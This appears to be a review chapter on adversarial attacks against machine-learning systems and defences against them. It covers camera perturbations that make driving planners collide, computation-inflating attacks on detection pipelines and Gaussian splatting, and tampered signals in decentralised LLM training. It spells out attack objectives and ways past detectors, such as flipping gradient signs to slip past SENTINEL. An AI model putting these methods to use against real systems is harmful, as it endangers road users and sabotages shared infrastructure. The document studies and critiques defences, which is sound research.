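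Suppose one path stays in the lane with a score of 2.0, and another ends 3 metres to the left with a score of 1.8. The planner picks the lane, and raising the other path's score slightly doesn't change that choice. But with β = 1, the average lies 1.35 metres to the left, and it moves by about 7 centimetres when the second score rises by 0.1. The attack can use this gradient to raise the second score until it passes 2.0 and the real planner switches paths.

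The attack's loss rewards three kinds of dangerous path: driving far ahead without swerving, drifting sideways, and changing speed abruptly. It doesn't need to know the correct path. Bouzidi and colleagues changed only the front camera's image, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and 20 steps of PGD. They tested the attack on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings. Its driving score runs from 0 to 1 and drops to 0 for any run with a collision for which the car is at fault or a departure from the drivable area. The table gives the results before and after the attack:

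| Planner | Candidate paths | Driving score | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 0.91 → 0.37 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 2.0% → 32.0% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 0.78 → 0.16 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 3.5% → 60.4% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 0.83 → 0.22 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.4% → 47.9% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 0.83 → 0.50 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 1.0% → 10.5% |

The paper's conclusion gives 60.4% as the highest collision rate, but its results table lists that figure as GTRS-DP's off-road rate. The paper also reports a 100% success rate for every planner, which means little because any drop in the driving score counts as a success. By that measure, a patch of random colours succeeded 100% of the time against GTRS-Aug on one recording without causing any extra collisions.

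GTRS-Dense and GTRS-Aug have separate scoring heads for collisions, staying on the road and other aspects of safety. These heads all use the same attacked features, so they are not independent checks. GTRS-Dense was the most robust, but GTRS-Aug did almost as badly as GTRS-DP, which has no such heads.

The goal of the attack mattered more than the amount of disturbance. An attack that changed the image network's features as much as possible left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at 1.0%. Maximising the planner's training loss raised it to 9.1%, and a variant developed for robot policies raised it to 21.0%. All three had the same pixel budget as the main attack, which raised the rate to 38.4%.

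The feature attack also contradicts part of the paper's theory. Suppose the safe path's score exceeds a dangerous path's by m, and the scoring heads have a Lipschitz constant of L with respect to the features. A change of size d in the features moves each score by at most Ld, so the order can't reverse unless d is at least m/(2L). Bouzidi and colleagues state that any larger change reverses it. This doesn't follow, because a larger change may be in a direction that hardly affects the scores.

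### From altered pixels to printed patches

Computing the changes takes one to two seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. An attacker can instead prepare one pattern in advance and add it to every image. In a separate comparison, such a pattern raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 0.9% to 34.7%, while changes computed separately for each image raised it to 44.3%. *UniAda* (2026) describes a similar attack on three older systems that output steering and acceleration directly. One pattern disturbed both controls and increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method did.

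Either pattern requires access to the camera feed. A patch on another vehicle doesn't, and it did much less harm. Bouzidi and colleagues pasted a patch onto the image of the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres away:

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
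| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

Even these figures are probably too high for a printed patch on a road. The researchers tested each patch on the same recording they had optimised it for, and they pasted it in digitally, so it was not subject to the lighting and camera processing that weaken many printed patterns.

An attacker without access to the planner would find the attack harder. A pattern optimised for GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's driving score only from 0.86 to 0.78. Patterns had almost no effect when transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, whose image networks and resolutions differ from DiffusionDrive's.

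Simple changes to the input gave little protection. Smoothing the images lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2%, but GTRS-DP's stayed at about 54%. Adding random noise raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 37.3% to 41.2%. The attacks were not designed to overcome these defences, so an adaptive attack might cause even more collisions. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest checking the chosen path with fixed geometric rules before the car follows it, but they did not test this. Such a check would need a reliable list of nearby objects, preferably from a sensor other than the attacked camera.

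### Adversarial training for each module

Module-wise adaptive adversarial training defends against noise inside an end-to-end system. It adds adversarial noise to the input of each module, including the camera images. The noise is chosen to increase the combined loss of the whole system instead of one module's own loss, so each module learns to cope with the upstream errors that most affect the final result.

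The combined loss is a weighted sum, and its weights are difficult to choose because the tracking, mapping and planning errors have different units and fall at different rates. With fixed weights, one module can dominate the training while another hardly improves. The method therefore adjusts the weights during training according to how much each module's loss has fallen so far.

The method's developers report that it performs 5% to 10% better on nuScenes than common forms of adversarial training, under both white-box and black-box attacks on several end-to-end systems. They also found it more robust in CARLA, including to ordinary image corruption. The gain is moderate, and as in other adversarial training, the attack steps greatly increase the computation needed for training.

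Internal noise is also an imperfect substitute for a camera attack. Some noise at the planner's input may not correspond to any possible image, and learning to resist it uses some of the planner's capacity. The system can also make its internal values larger so that noise of a fixed size matters less, as Goodfellow and colleagues saw in hidden layers. A fair test would run new attacks on the trained system through the camera, aiming to change the planned path.

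### Detecting attacked images with AD2

An attack detector can raise an alarm when camera images look wrong, without changing the driving system. Sahu and colleagues first measured how much harm such images do by testing two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator with three simulated attacks. One blurs the image, as can happen when sound waves disturb a camera's stabiliser. Another adds faint patterns that object detectors mistake for objects, and the third adds coloured strips like those caused by electromagnetic interference. The attacker couldn't query the driving systems, and the other sensors worked normally.

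The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, hitting a pedestrian by 0.5 and running a red light by 0.7. The false-object attack in the table has a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, and the interference is at its highest setting:

| Attack | Images attacked | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|---|
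| None | none | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur | all | 0.13 | 1.5 |
| Blur | every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur | every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| False objects | all | 5.4 | 50 |
| False objects | every 4th | 21.6 | 35 |
| False objects | every 11th | 60 | 42 |
| Interference | all | 0.26 | 60 |
| Interference | every 4th | 100 | 12.6 |
| Interference | every 11th | 21.6 | 100 |

Continuous blur was disastrous for both systems. The other results are less clear, because all the scores come from a single 1,130-metre route, where one collision with a vehicle reduces the score to 60 and three reduce it to 21.6. Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than under none, because in the normal run it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the car's actions. But the two systems differ in other ways, so this only weakly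 supports adding such a controller.

The AD2 detector checks for inconsistencies between cameras and over time. A small network summarises each of three overlapping camera views as 64 numbers. Two attention modules, which are network components that compare their inputs with each other, then process these summaries. One compares the three views, and the other compares the current images with the previous ones. The detector then labels the input as normal or as one of the three attacks.

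AD2 labelled all 4,450 test examples correctly. CyberDet, an earlier detector, got 98.1% right with about 20 times as many parameters. AD2 needs 0.16 milliseconds per example, so it could easily keep up with a camera that takes 20 images a second.

AD2's perfect score comes from a narrow test, because it had trained on the same three attacks, though on a different route. Two methods that learned only what normal images look like got about 40% right. They recognised blur but could not reliably tell the other attacks from normal driving. AD2 might do no better against an attack it hasn't seen.

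False alarms could also be a problem. Even with no false alarms on the test's 1,780 normal examples, the true rate could be as high as 0.17%, or about two a minute at 20 images a second. Sahu and colleagues did not connect the detector to a driving system, so they did not measure whether an alarm would prevent a crash. Their attackers also knew nothing about AD2. Sahu and colleagues argue that precise acoustic or electromagnetic attacks would be difficult in practice, but this argument doesn't apply to attackers who alter the images digitally.

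### Error propagation in end-to-end systems

A plausible advantage of joint training is that the planner learns from the imperfect features it will receive in use, so it can learn to ignore common mistakes. DiffusionDrive resists large but undirected changes in its features, which is consistent with this.

The advantage doesn't extend to errors that an attacker chooses. UniAD's modules were trained together, but changing only the camera images raised its planning error from 1.09 to 2.90 metres. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose to 38.4% when the attack targeted the path instead of the features. Similarly, the modular planners in CARLA handled typical detector errors but failed on a few carefully chosen ones.

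None of these studies ran the same attack on a modular and an end-to-end system with the same sensors and routes, so we can't tell from them which design passes on less error. Sadeghi and colleagues had to run the planner repeatedly to find harmful errors, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues got the direction of their attack from a backward pass. The lack of a gradient makes harmful errors harder to find in a modular system, but it doesn't make the system less sensitive to them.

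### Simulator results and road evidence

The collision rates above come from different kinds of test, and none of them counts crashes of real cars:

| Study | Input to the system | What happens after a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and colleagues | True positions with added errors | The simulated car moves, and other cars keep to fixed paths |
| Wang and colleagues | Real recorded images | The recording continues unchanged |
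| Bouzidi and colleagues | Real recorded images | A simulator follows the planned path among recorded traffic |
| Sahu and colleagues | Computer-generated images | The simulated car moves and receives new images |

Recordings contain realistic images, but they can't show what the cameras would see after the car leaves its recorded path. A planner might correct a mistake when it processes the next image, or the mistake might lead to a situation the planner has never encountered. Other drivers might also brake or swerve. A simulator such as CARLA includes some of these effects, but its images look different from real ones.

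*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a platform that combines the two approaches by generating realistic camera images for simulated traffic as the car moves. UniAD and VAD, another end-to-end system, drove notably worse there when surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially. Their failures therefore don't depend on the artificial look of older simulators, though generated images can still differ from real ones. Sahu and colleagues left real-vehicle tests to later work because covering enough situations would be expensive.

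## Attacks that raise a pipeline's computing cost

False detections can harm a driving system by changing its planned path, but they also add computation, because later stages have to process every object the detector reports. An attacker who adds enough false detections can make a pipeline's answers arrive too late or require too much computation, even if the answers are correct. Unlike the attacks that make a solver return NaN, this one needs no undefined value, and every component works as its designers intended but runs far more often.

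Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, found this pattern in attacks on many kinds of models. Early examples targeted a single model. Most object detectors propose many overlapping boxes, then compare them with each other to remove duplicates. *Overload* (2023) describes an attack that adds so many false boxes that one image takes about ten times as long to process on a small Nvidia computer. Other models save time by running only part of their network on easy inputs. According to *MOAT* (2026), a small change to an image can make such a model do nearly as much computation as running its whole network, while barely changing its output.

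Slowing one stage may have little effect on the whole pipeline. Suppose the stages run one after another, and one of them normally takes a share s of the total time. If an attack makes that stage a times slower, the pipeline becomes

1 + s(a − 1)

times slower. Gu and colleagues cite SlowTrack, an attack on the cameras of driving systems, which made object tracking 454 times slower on average but the whole perception pipeline only 28 times slower. By this formula, tracking normally took about 6% of the time.

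### Cost as a sum over a path

In many pipelines, one model's output also decides which models run next. A traffic camera's detector may send people to a face recogniser and cars to a number-plate reader, and ignore everything else. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AESOP*, designed an attack that exploits this choice. They call the components that an input activates its execution path, and add up the cost along it:

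C(x) = Σ c_v n_v, summed over the components v on the path of x.

Here c_v is the cost of one call to component v, and n_v is the number of calls that the earlier stages send to it. Both can depend on the input. The researchers measure cost mainly in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a GFLOP is a billion FLOPs.

The attacker looks for the change within the perturbation budget that makes C(x + δ) as large as possible. AESOP splits this task into choosing a path and then finding a change that sends as much work as possible down it:

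1. Measure the cost of each component, the number of results it produces and the rules that pass them on.
2. Score each component by how much an attack can multiply its cost: score(v) = C_attacked(v) / C_clean(v) − 1.
3. Add up the scores along each path and pick the path with the highest total.
4. Change the image by gradient steps that raise a weighted sum of losses, one for each component on the path. The weight of a component is its score divided by the path's total.

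For example, if an attack can triple the detector's computation and multiply the plate reader's by 99, their scores are 2 and 98, and their weights are 0.02 and 0.98. The losses can come from existing attacks on single models. Such attacks typically raise the detector's confidence in possible objects rather than directly maximizing the number of detections, because that number changes in jumps and has no useful derivative.

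### People or number plates

Li and colleagues use the traffic camera to illustrate the choice of which path to attack. They report that the plate reader uses 332 GFLOPs per call and the person recogniser 10.4, so a hundred false cars would add 33,200 GFLOPs, compared with 1,040 for a hundred false people. In their results, an attack on the car branch multiplied the pipeline's total computation by 1,254, compared with 41 for an attack on the person branch.

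These two factors don't appear in the paper's results tables, which show a smaller difference for the same pipeline:

| Target of the attack | People per image | Cars per image | Computation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 0.25 | 1× | 0.04 s |
| Both branches equally | 936 | 120 | 412× | 12.0 s |
| People only | 1,076 | 0.02 | 336× | 13.7 s |
| Cars only (AESOP's choice) | 0.29 | 982 | 983× | 3.9 s |

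Attacking cars makes the pipeline do about three times as much computation as attacking people. Dividing the total computation by the number of calls gives about 10 GFLOPs per car and 3 per person. In a later, more realistic version of the pipeline, Li and colleagues used larger models that need 332 GFLOPs per car and 10.4 per person, a ratio of about thirty.

The best path depends on the attacker's aim. The attack on people, the path that AESOP rejects, used a third of the computation but took more than three times as long, because the program ran its many small calls mostly one after another. That path is therefore the better choice for an attacker who wants to delay the traffic camera.

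A related weakness of the scoring formula is that c_v cancels out if each call takes the same amount of computation before and after the attack. The score then measures only the growth in the number of calls. The plate reader scores higher here because cars were rarer than people in the clean images, not because reading a plate takes more computation. Comparing how many operations each path would add avoids this problem.

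### Results on five pipelines

Li and colleagues compared AESOP with Overload, SlowTrack and Phantom Sponges, three attacks that target only the detector. All had white-box access, 400 steps and a perturbation budget of 4% of the pixel range, or about 10 on the 0–255 scale.

| Pipeline | Computation, best detector attack | Computation, AESOP | Time per image, clean → AESOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic monitoring | 103× | 329× | 0.045 → 13.7 s |
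| Wildlife monitoring | 22× | 2,028× | 0.021 → 8.8 s |
| Smart home alerts | 7× | 870× | 5.7 → 11.7 s |
| Expressway surveillance | 117× | 2,407× | 0.022 → 5.8 s |
| Missing-child alerts | 112× | 622× | 5.0 → 24.7 s |

The largest increase in time was 419-fold, in wildlife monitoring. Li and colleagues describe that pipeline as sending only elephants to a second classifier. But in another of their tests, about 870 false giraffes per image and almost no elephants raised its computation 1,378-fold, so false detections of other animals also increased computation. Phantom Sponges reduced the pipeline's computation to 0.96 times the normal amount.

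The traffic row appears to contain an error. Its computation and time figures are identical to those for the attack on people in the earlier table, so the computation figure seems too low for AESOP's chosen path and the time figure too high.

The smart home and missing-child pipelines end with a large language model, which receives only a short summary however many objects the detector reports, so their running times grew little. The reported computation almost certainly omits the language model. The smart home pipeline reportedly uses 3.25 GFLOPs per image when not under attack, but a language model with 72 billion parameters needs roughly 145 GFLOPs to process a single word or part of a word. Total computation therefore grew by far less than 870-fold.

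The attack was much weaker with gray-box access. The attacker knew how the components were connected and could measure their running times, but had to craft the images on a different detector. Computation rose by a factor of 3.6 to 58, and time by a factor of up to 19. The 58-fold increase occurred in expressway surveillance with a small detector. A larger detector in the same pipeline led to twice as much computation in absolute terms but only a 16-fold increase, because it normally required more computation. Reporting only multiples can therefore make a detector that normally needs little computation look more vulnerable than it is.

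### Defences in a production-like pipeline

The main limitation of these results is that the five pipelines used untrained weights. The amount of computation in one call depends mostly on a network's design, so an untrained plate reader can stand in for a trained one. But the number of objects that reach it depends on what the models recognise, so untrained models can't give a realistic count.

Li and colleagues therefore built a version of the traffic pipeline from fully trained models, with queues between the components as in commercial systems. They ran ten clean images through it, then ten attacked ones under various defences:

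| Configuration | Images per second | Plate-reader calls | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Higher threshold and batches of 16 | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Batches of 16 and limited buffers | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| All three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

The higher threshold discarded detections with a confidence below 0.5 instead of 0.25. It helped little because the attack produces false cars that the detector reports with high confidence. Processing the calls in batches saved time but not computation. Limited buffers, which discard new items when full, restored most of the speed by dropping 96.7% of the detections, but dropped none with clean images.

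Li and colleagues conclude that a camera protected in this way would miss 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. The experiment doesn't measure this, because nearly all the dropped detections were false. But a full buffer drops detections regardless of whether they are real, so it would probably drop many real ones too.

A few attacked images can slow the pipeline for everyone. Throughput fell from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second when one image in 100 was attacked, and to 0.04 when ten were. With one attacked image, adding random noise to the images or smoothing them brought throughput back to between 0.52 and 0.58. A filter trained to recognise attacked images caught the one attacked image in three of five trials. With ten attacked images, it caught eight, but the other two still caused about 1,900 plate-reader calls.

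The attacker in these tests did not prepare for the noise or smoothing, but Gu and colleagues describe a test with one who did. The target system handles easy images on a local device and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. The attack lowered the local model's confidence, which raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. In a simulation, the slowest 1% of other users' requests then took about ten times as long. Twelve kinds of image preprocessing, including JPEG compression and added noise, failed to stop the attack once the attacker used BPDA and EOT.

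Adversarial training can also protect running time. In *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), Gu and colleagues apply it to object detectors and report that it raised detection speed under attack from 13 to 43 images per second on a small computer. The tests did not cover an attack that sends detections down a path requiring more computation.

### Limits on the work that enters a stage

A more reliable defence is to limit the number of calls. If the plate reader accepts at most 20 cars per image and each call uses at most 332 GFLOPs, no image can make it use more than 6,640 GFLOPs. The limit works without attack detection, but it discards real cars whenever an image contains more than 20.

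The limit has to apply before the expensive step. Gu and colleagues make this point about a common YOLO setting that limits how many boxes leave the duplicate-removal step. In an independent test of four attacks, lowering this setting from 300 to 10 reduced the output from 152–300 boxes to 6–8. The detector still had to compare all the candidate boxes, so the setting protected only the later stages and did not make duplicate removal faster.

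The attacked detectors in the traffic and wildlife tests passed on about 980 to 1,280 objects per image. The usual limit of 300 would have cut the computation AESOP added by roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. The production-like pipeline used RT-DETR, a detector that normally considers 300 candidate objects per image, yet the pipeline's plate reader received about 930 calls per image. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

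Even detectors that always do the same amount of work can be made to overload a later stage. *TrackFlood* (2026) targets detectors that need no duplicate removal. Gu and colleagues report that the attack changed the detector's running time by at most 1% but slowed the tracker that follows it. With a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale, the pipeline with the ByteTrack tracker became at most 1.47 times slower and still met every deadline. With a budget of 32, one pipeline became 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline.

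Separate limits also don't guarantee that the whole pipeline will be fast enough, because an attacker can stay just below each one and still exceed the total time available. Li and colleagues suggest setting a budget for each path and monitoring for unusual use of paths that need a lot of computation, but they did not test either.

### Poisoned photographs in 3D reconstruction

The amount of computation needed for training can also depend on the input. 3D Gaussian splatting uses photographs to model a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs called Gaussians. A differentiable renderer turns the cloud into images, and training adjusts the blobs until the images match the photographs. When the gradient with respect to a blob's position exceeds a threshold, the program adds more blobs to capture the missing detail. Some companies offer this training as a service, using photographs that customers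 upload.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Poison-splat*, altered the photographs so that training would need far more blobs. They state the attack as two nested problems:

maximise C(G*) over the altered photographs V′, where G* minimises the reconstruction error on V′.

The cost C has no useful derivative, because the program adds whole blobs. The attack instead maximises the total variation of the images, which is the sum over all pixels of

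√(d_right² + d_down²),

where the two terms are the differences in brightness from the pixel to the right and the pixel below. Rough textures have a high total variation and need many blobs.

Roughening each photograph separately works less well because the false details disagree between views. The attacker therefore trains a stand-in 3D model and repeatedly renders one view of it, roughens that view within the budget, and updates the model to match.

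When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, it raised peak memory use for a scene of a room from 12.3 to 46.2 GB and training time from 25 to 48 minutes. For a courthouse, memory use rose by only 11%. Without a limit on pixel changes, memory use for a model ship rose almost 22-fold, to 81 GB. The altered photographs also increased the computing resources used by Scaffold-GS, a variant of the method that the attacker had not used, but memory use rose by at most 60% in the listed tests with a limit.

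An upper limit on the number of blobs contains the cost but spoils the result, since the program spends its blobs on false details. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RemedyGS*, measured this and tested an alternative. A small network checks each photograph for signs of the attack, and a second network cleans the suspicious ones. The table gives averages for nine real scenes. PSNR measures how closely the rendered images match real ones, and higher is better:

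| Photographs and defence | Peak memory | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no defence | 12.1 GB | 27.5 dB |
| Poisoned, no defence | 24.0 GB | 24.7 dB |
| Poisoned, limited number of blobs | 13.2 GB | 22.6 dB |
| Poisoned, smoothed | 9.1 GB | 26.4 dB |
| Poisoned, RemedyGS | 10.6 GB | 27.3 dB |

The limit allowed more blobs on average than the clean scenes needed, yet quality was lower than with no defence. Smoothing did better on these scenes but badly damaged some clean images of small objects, lowering the PSNR of one from 35.5 to 22.9 dB. RemedyGS avoids most of this damage because its detector leaves most clean photographs unchanged.

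RemedyGS also withstood an attack that kept the poisoned photographs statistically closer to the clean ones. That attack did not use the gradients of the two defending networks, so a stronger adaptive attack might still defeat them.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Defense Against Resource-Targeting Attack in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, instead remove suspicious blobs during training, targeting very thin ones that few camera views capture. They also penalise fine patterns that run mainly in one direction. On the same nine scenes, this reduced average memory use under attack from 24.4 to 11.5 GB, slightly below the clean level. Training under attack took 31 minutes with the defence and 41 without it, compared with 25 for clean photographs. The method also removed between 45% and 77% of the blobs when the photographs were clean, so it doesn't remove only blobs that the attack added.

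## Tampering with the signals between training stages

A model with billions of parameters may not fit on one graphics card, so engineers often divide its layers among several machines, a method called pipeline parallelism. During training, each machine sends activations forward to the next one and activation gradients back to the one before it. In a company's data centre, one owner controls all the machines, but in decentralised training, volunteers or paid strangers provide them over the internet. Any of these machines can send false values to its neighbours.

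### How one false message changes several updates

Suppose three workers hold one parameter each and compute

h₁ = a·x, h₂ = b·h₁, y = c·h₂,

with the loss ½(y − t)². If a = 2, b = 3, c = 1, x = 1 and t = 5, the forward pass gives 2, 6 and 6, so the output is 1 too high. The table shows the derivatives of the loss that the workers use for their updates, with an honest and a dishonest middle worker:

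| Middle worker | Derivative for a | Derivative for b | Derivative for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Sends −6 forward instead of 6 | −33 | −22 | 66 |
| Sends −3 back instead of 3 | −3 | 2 | 6 |

The false activation changes all three updates and reverses two of them. The first and last workers calculated correctly, so checking their arithmetic would not reveal the tampering. The false gradient changes only the earlier stage's update, at least until the next forward pass uses the altered parameter.

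### Why robust averaging does not carry over

Most earlier defences for distributed training assume data parallelism, in which every worker has a full copy of the model. The workers compute gradients for the same parameters on different data, and a server averages the results. A single Byzantine worker, which may send any value, can ruin the average. If five workers send 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and −300 for the same parameter, the mean is −57.6, but the median is 2.9. Krum, an aggregation rule from 2017, applies a similar idea to whole gradients by choosing the one closest to its neighbours.

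*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2023) explains why such rules don't fit a pipeline. In a single pipeline, each stage receives only one set of values and has nothing to compare it with. Activations also vary more with the training data than gradients do. Even if several pipelines run side by side, the next stage needs the activations for its own piece of text, so an average over other texts would be useless.

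Large training runs often combine the two methods by giving each stage several workers with identical parameters. These workers average their parameter gradients after the backward pass, and a rule such as Krum can protect that step. But by then, honest workers may have computed their gradients from false values. Suppose a randomly placed quarter of the workers at each of 13 stages tamper with the signals. The chance that a given pipeline contains no attacker is 0.75¹³, or about 2.4%, so almost every parameter gradient is wrong even though most workers at every stage are honest.

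### Checking by duplicated computation

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with up to 7 billion parameters on six computing resources, assuming the first and last stages were honest. In a fixed share of training steps, a randomly chosen middle stage either reversed the sign of its activations or replaced its gradients with random noise. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better. When the attacker tampered with gradients in 70% of steps, a 350-million-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30 to 2,128.

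At an attack rate of 30%, 7 of the 12 attacked models scored better than the same models without an attack. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network to prevent overfitting. The unattacked models are therefore a poor baseline.

Their defence gives each stage a copy of the previous stage's layers:

1. Each stage sends its output to the next stage, together with the input it used.
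2. The next stage runs that input through its copy of the sender's layers and checks that the result matches the output.
3. Each stage also sends its output directly to the stage two places further on, which uses it to check the input in the first step.

The third step is necessary because an attacker could choose a false input, compute the matching output correctly and send both. The researchers had switched off dropout because its randomness would make the copies disagree.

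A mismatch doesn't show which stage is at fault, because the stage that reports it may be sending a false report. Routing all messages through a trusted server narrows the possible sources from three stages to two. Training can then continue without a restart if the server sends the data around both stages for that step.

The defence kept the 350-million-parameter model's perplexity on web text at 35 when half of all steps had false activations, compared with 3,564 without it. All eight defended models scored better than the clean ones, probably because skipping layers reduced overfitting. The experiment shows that the defence prevents the collapse, but not how much it reduces accuracy in a well-tuned training run.

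The main drawback is the amount of computation, since every layer has to run twice. Checking only random samples would take less, but some attacks do serious damage within a few steps.

### Running averages at trusted verifiers

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, avoid repeating the work. They place trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages and send every message through them. A verifier doesn't know the correct values, but it knows what messages at that stage normally look like. It keeps a running average m of the activations h from all d workers at the stage:

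mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · (h₁ + … + h_d)/d.

With β = 0.9, each step replaces a tenth of the average. The verifier keeps a second average for gradients, with β = 0.8. It then compares every new message with the relevant average in four ways:

- the average absolute difference between the values;
- the squared difference after rescaling both sets of values to the same mean and spread;
- the share of values with the opposite sign;
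- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed along random directions.

The limits for these distances come from recent messages that passed. The verifier takes the distances from the last 100 steps, finds their median and quartiles, and flags a message if

|distance − median| ≥ k × (upper quartile − lower quartile).

For example, if the median is 0.50, the quartiles are 0.48 and 0.52, and k is 1.5, the verifier accepts distances between 0.44 and 0.56. It also flags distances that are too small, so a worker can't skip the computation and send back the average. The program adjusts k to keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

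A worker loses its place after five violations, or after one if the distance is about 100 times the limit. After 100 steps in a row without a violation, the verifier subtracts one from the worker's count, so an honest worker can recover from an occasional false alarm.

False activations also make the outputs of later, honest workers look abnormal, as the error recursion would predict, so a verifier that flags a message notifies the later verifiers. They label further anomalies in that batch as inherited, don't count them as violations, and leave the affected values out of their averages. On the backward pass, the workers in that pipeline receive the running average of past gradients instead of the real ones. The same happens in the opposite direction when the false message is a gradient.

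If more than half of the workers at a stage look abnormal in the same step, the verifier treats this as a change in the data and clears all the flags. Attackers can exploit this rule. If three of a stage's eight workers are malicious and look abnormal, two false alarms about honest workers in the same step are enough to clear the attackers' flags too.

### Results with 128 workers

The main test used a Llama 3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. It had 16 stages with eight workers each, which the researchers simulated on up to 24 graphics cards. At each stage open to attack, two of the eight workers were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious workers became active at a time. Training lasted 5,000 steps, the first 1,000 without attacks. The table shows the final loss on C4, a collection of web text:

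| Attack | Loss, no verification | Loss, SENTINEL | Attackers banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.82 | none present |
| Activations set to zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Activations with reversed signs | 4.11 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Noise added to activations | 3.89 | 3.83 | 92% |
| Gradients set to one | 10.63 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients set to zero | 3.94 | 3.83 | 100% |
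| Subtle noise in place of gradients | 4.18 | 3.94 | 79% |
| Gradients with reversed signs | 3.89 | 3.89 | 0% |
| Gradients with 1% of signs flipped | 3.98 | 3.99 | 0% |

A model that gave equal probability to each of the about 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. Zeroing the activations therefore left the model no better than uniform guessing, whereas zeroing the gradients did little harm. Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute such differences to the fact that a false activation affects every stage's update. Activations are also orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, which leaves room for larger changes.

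Most banned workers lasted only six or seven steps, since a ban requires five violations. The most extreme false gradients led to a ban after one step.

The running average was essential. When the verifiers compared messages with the average of the current step alone, only 23% of the workers they banned were malicious, and the loss under delayed activations rose to 6.25. In a test with many kinds of attack at once, the four distances worked best together, giving a loss of 3.83. The absolute difference alone gave 3.88, and each of the other three alone gave more than 6.

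In that mixed test, three of the eight workers were malicious at each stage open to attack. The reported percentages correspond to bans for 36 of the 39 attackers and seven honest workers. The seven wrongful bans hardly affect the model, but they would matter to people who are paid for the use of their machines.

### The gradients that pass

On C4, SENTINEL caught none of the attackers who reversed gradients or flipped their signs at random. These attacks raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17, and so raised perplexity by 7% to 18%. The largest increase in loss is about a third of the 0.47 reduction achieved by training the same model six times as long, although Dolatabadi and colleagues regard the effect of undetected attacks as limited.

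The detector probably misses reversed gradient signs because gradients average out to nearly zero over many batches. If the running average for one value is 0.01 and the true gradient is 0.50, the difference is 0.49, and reversing the sign only raises it to 0.51. Activations usually have averages further from zero, so a reversed sign stands out.

On OpenWebText, another collection of web text, the verifiers did react to the attack that flips 1% of signs, but they banned 29 honest workers and only four attackers, judging from the percentages. The loss was slightly higher than without verification. It is unclear why flipping 1% of the signs did more harm than reversing all of them.

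These cases conflict with the paper's theory, which is meant to show that undetected attackers can do only limited damage. The proof assumes that the distance measure has a Lipschitz constant L. If a fraction γ of the workers each alter a message by at most ε, the measured distance changes by at most L(1 + γ)ε. An alteration is therefore certain to pass if

ε ≤ τ / (L(1 + γ)),

where τ is the detection limit. The paper then treats this as the largest alteration that can pass. That doesn't follow, because a Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee any reaction at all. Reversing a gradient alters it by twice its own length and barely changes the distance. A valid guarantee would need a measure that reacts at least a certain amount to every harmful change.

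### Adaptive attackers, collusion and larger models

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack. The attacker keeps a running average of its own past messages, using the same β as the verifier. It then sends an older version of that average, shifted towards a chosen target and disguised with a little noise. Without verification, the attack raised the loss to 7.78, whether it targeted activations or gradients. SENTINEL banned every attacker and kept the loss at 3.84 for attacks on activations and 3.82 for attacks on gradients.

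This is a weak test of an adaptive attacker. An attack that wrecks training so completely is far from the limit of what could pass unnoticed. Anyone who had read the paper's results could do more lasting damage by flipping the signs of gradients. A stronger test would search for the most harmful message that stays within all four limits.

Attackers who act at the same time are harder to detect. The detection method remained effective when up to 60% of the malicious workers attacked together, but above that share, false alarms about honest workers rose sharply.

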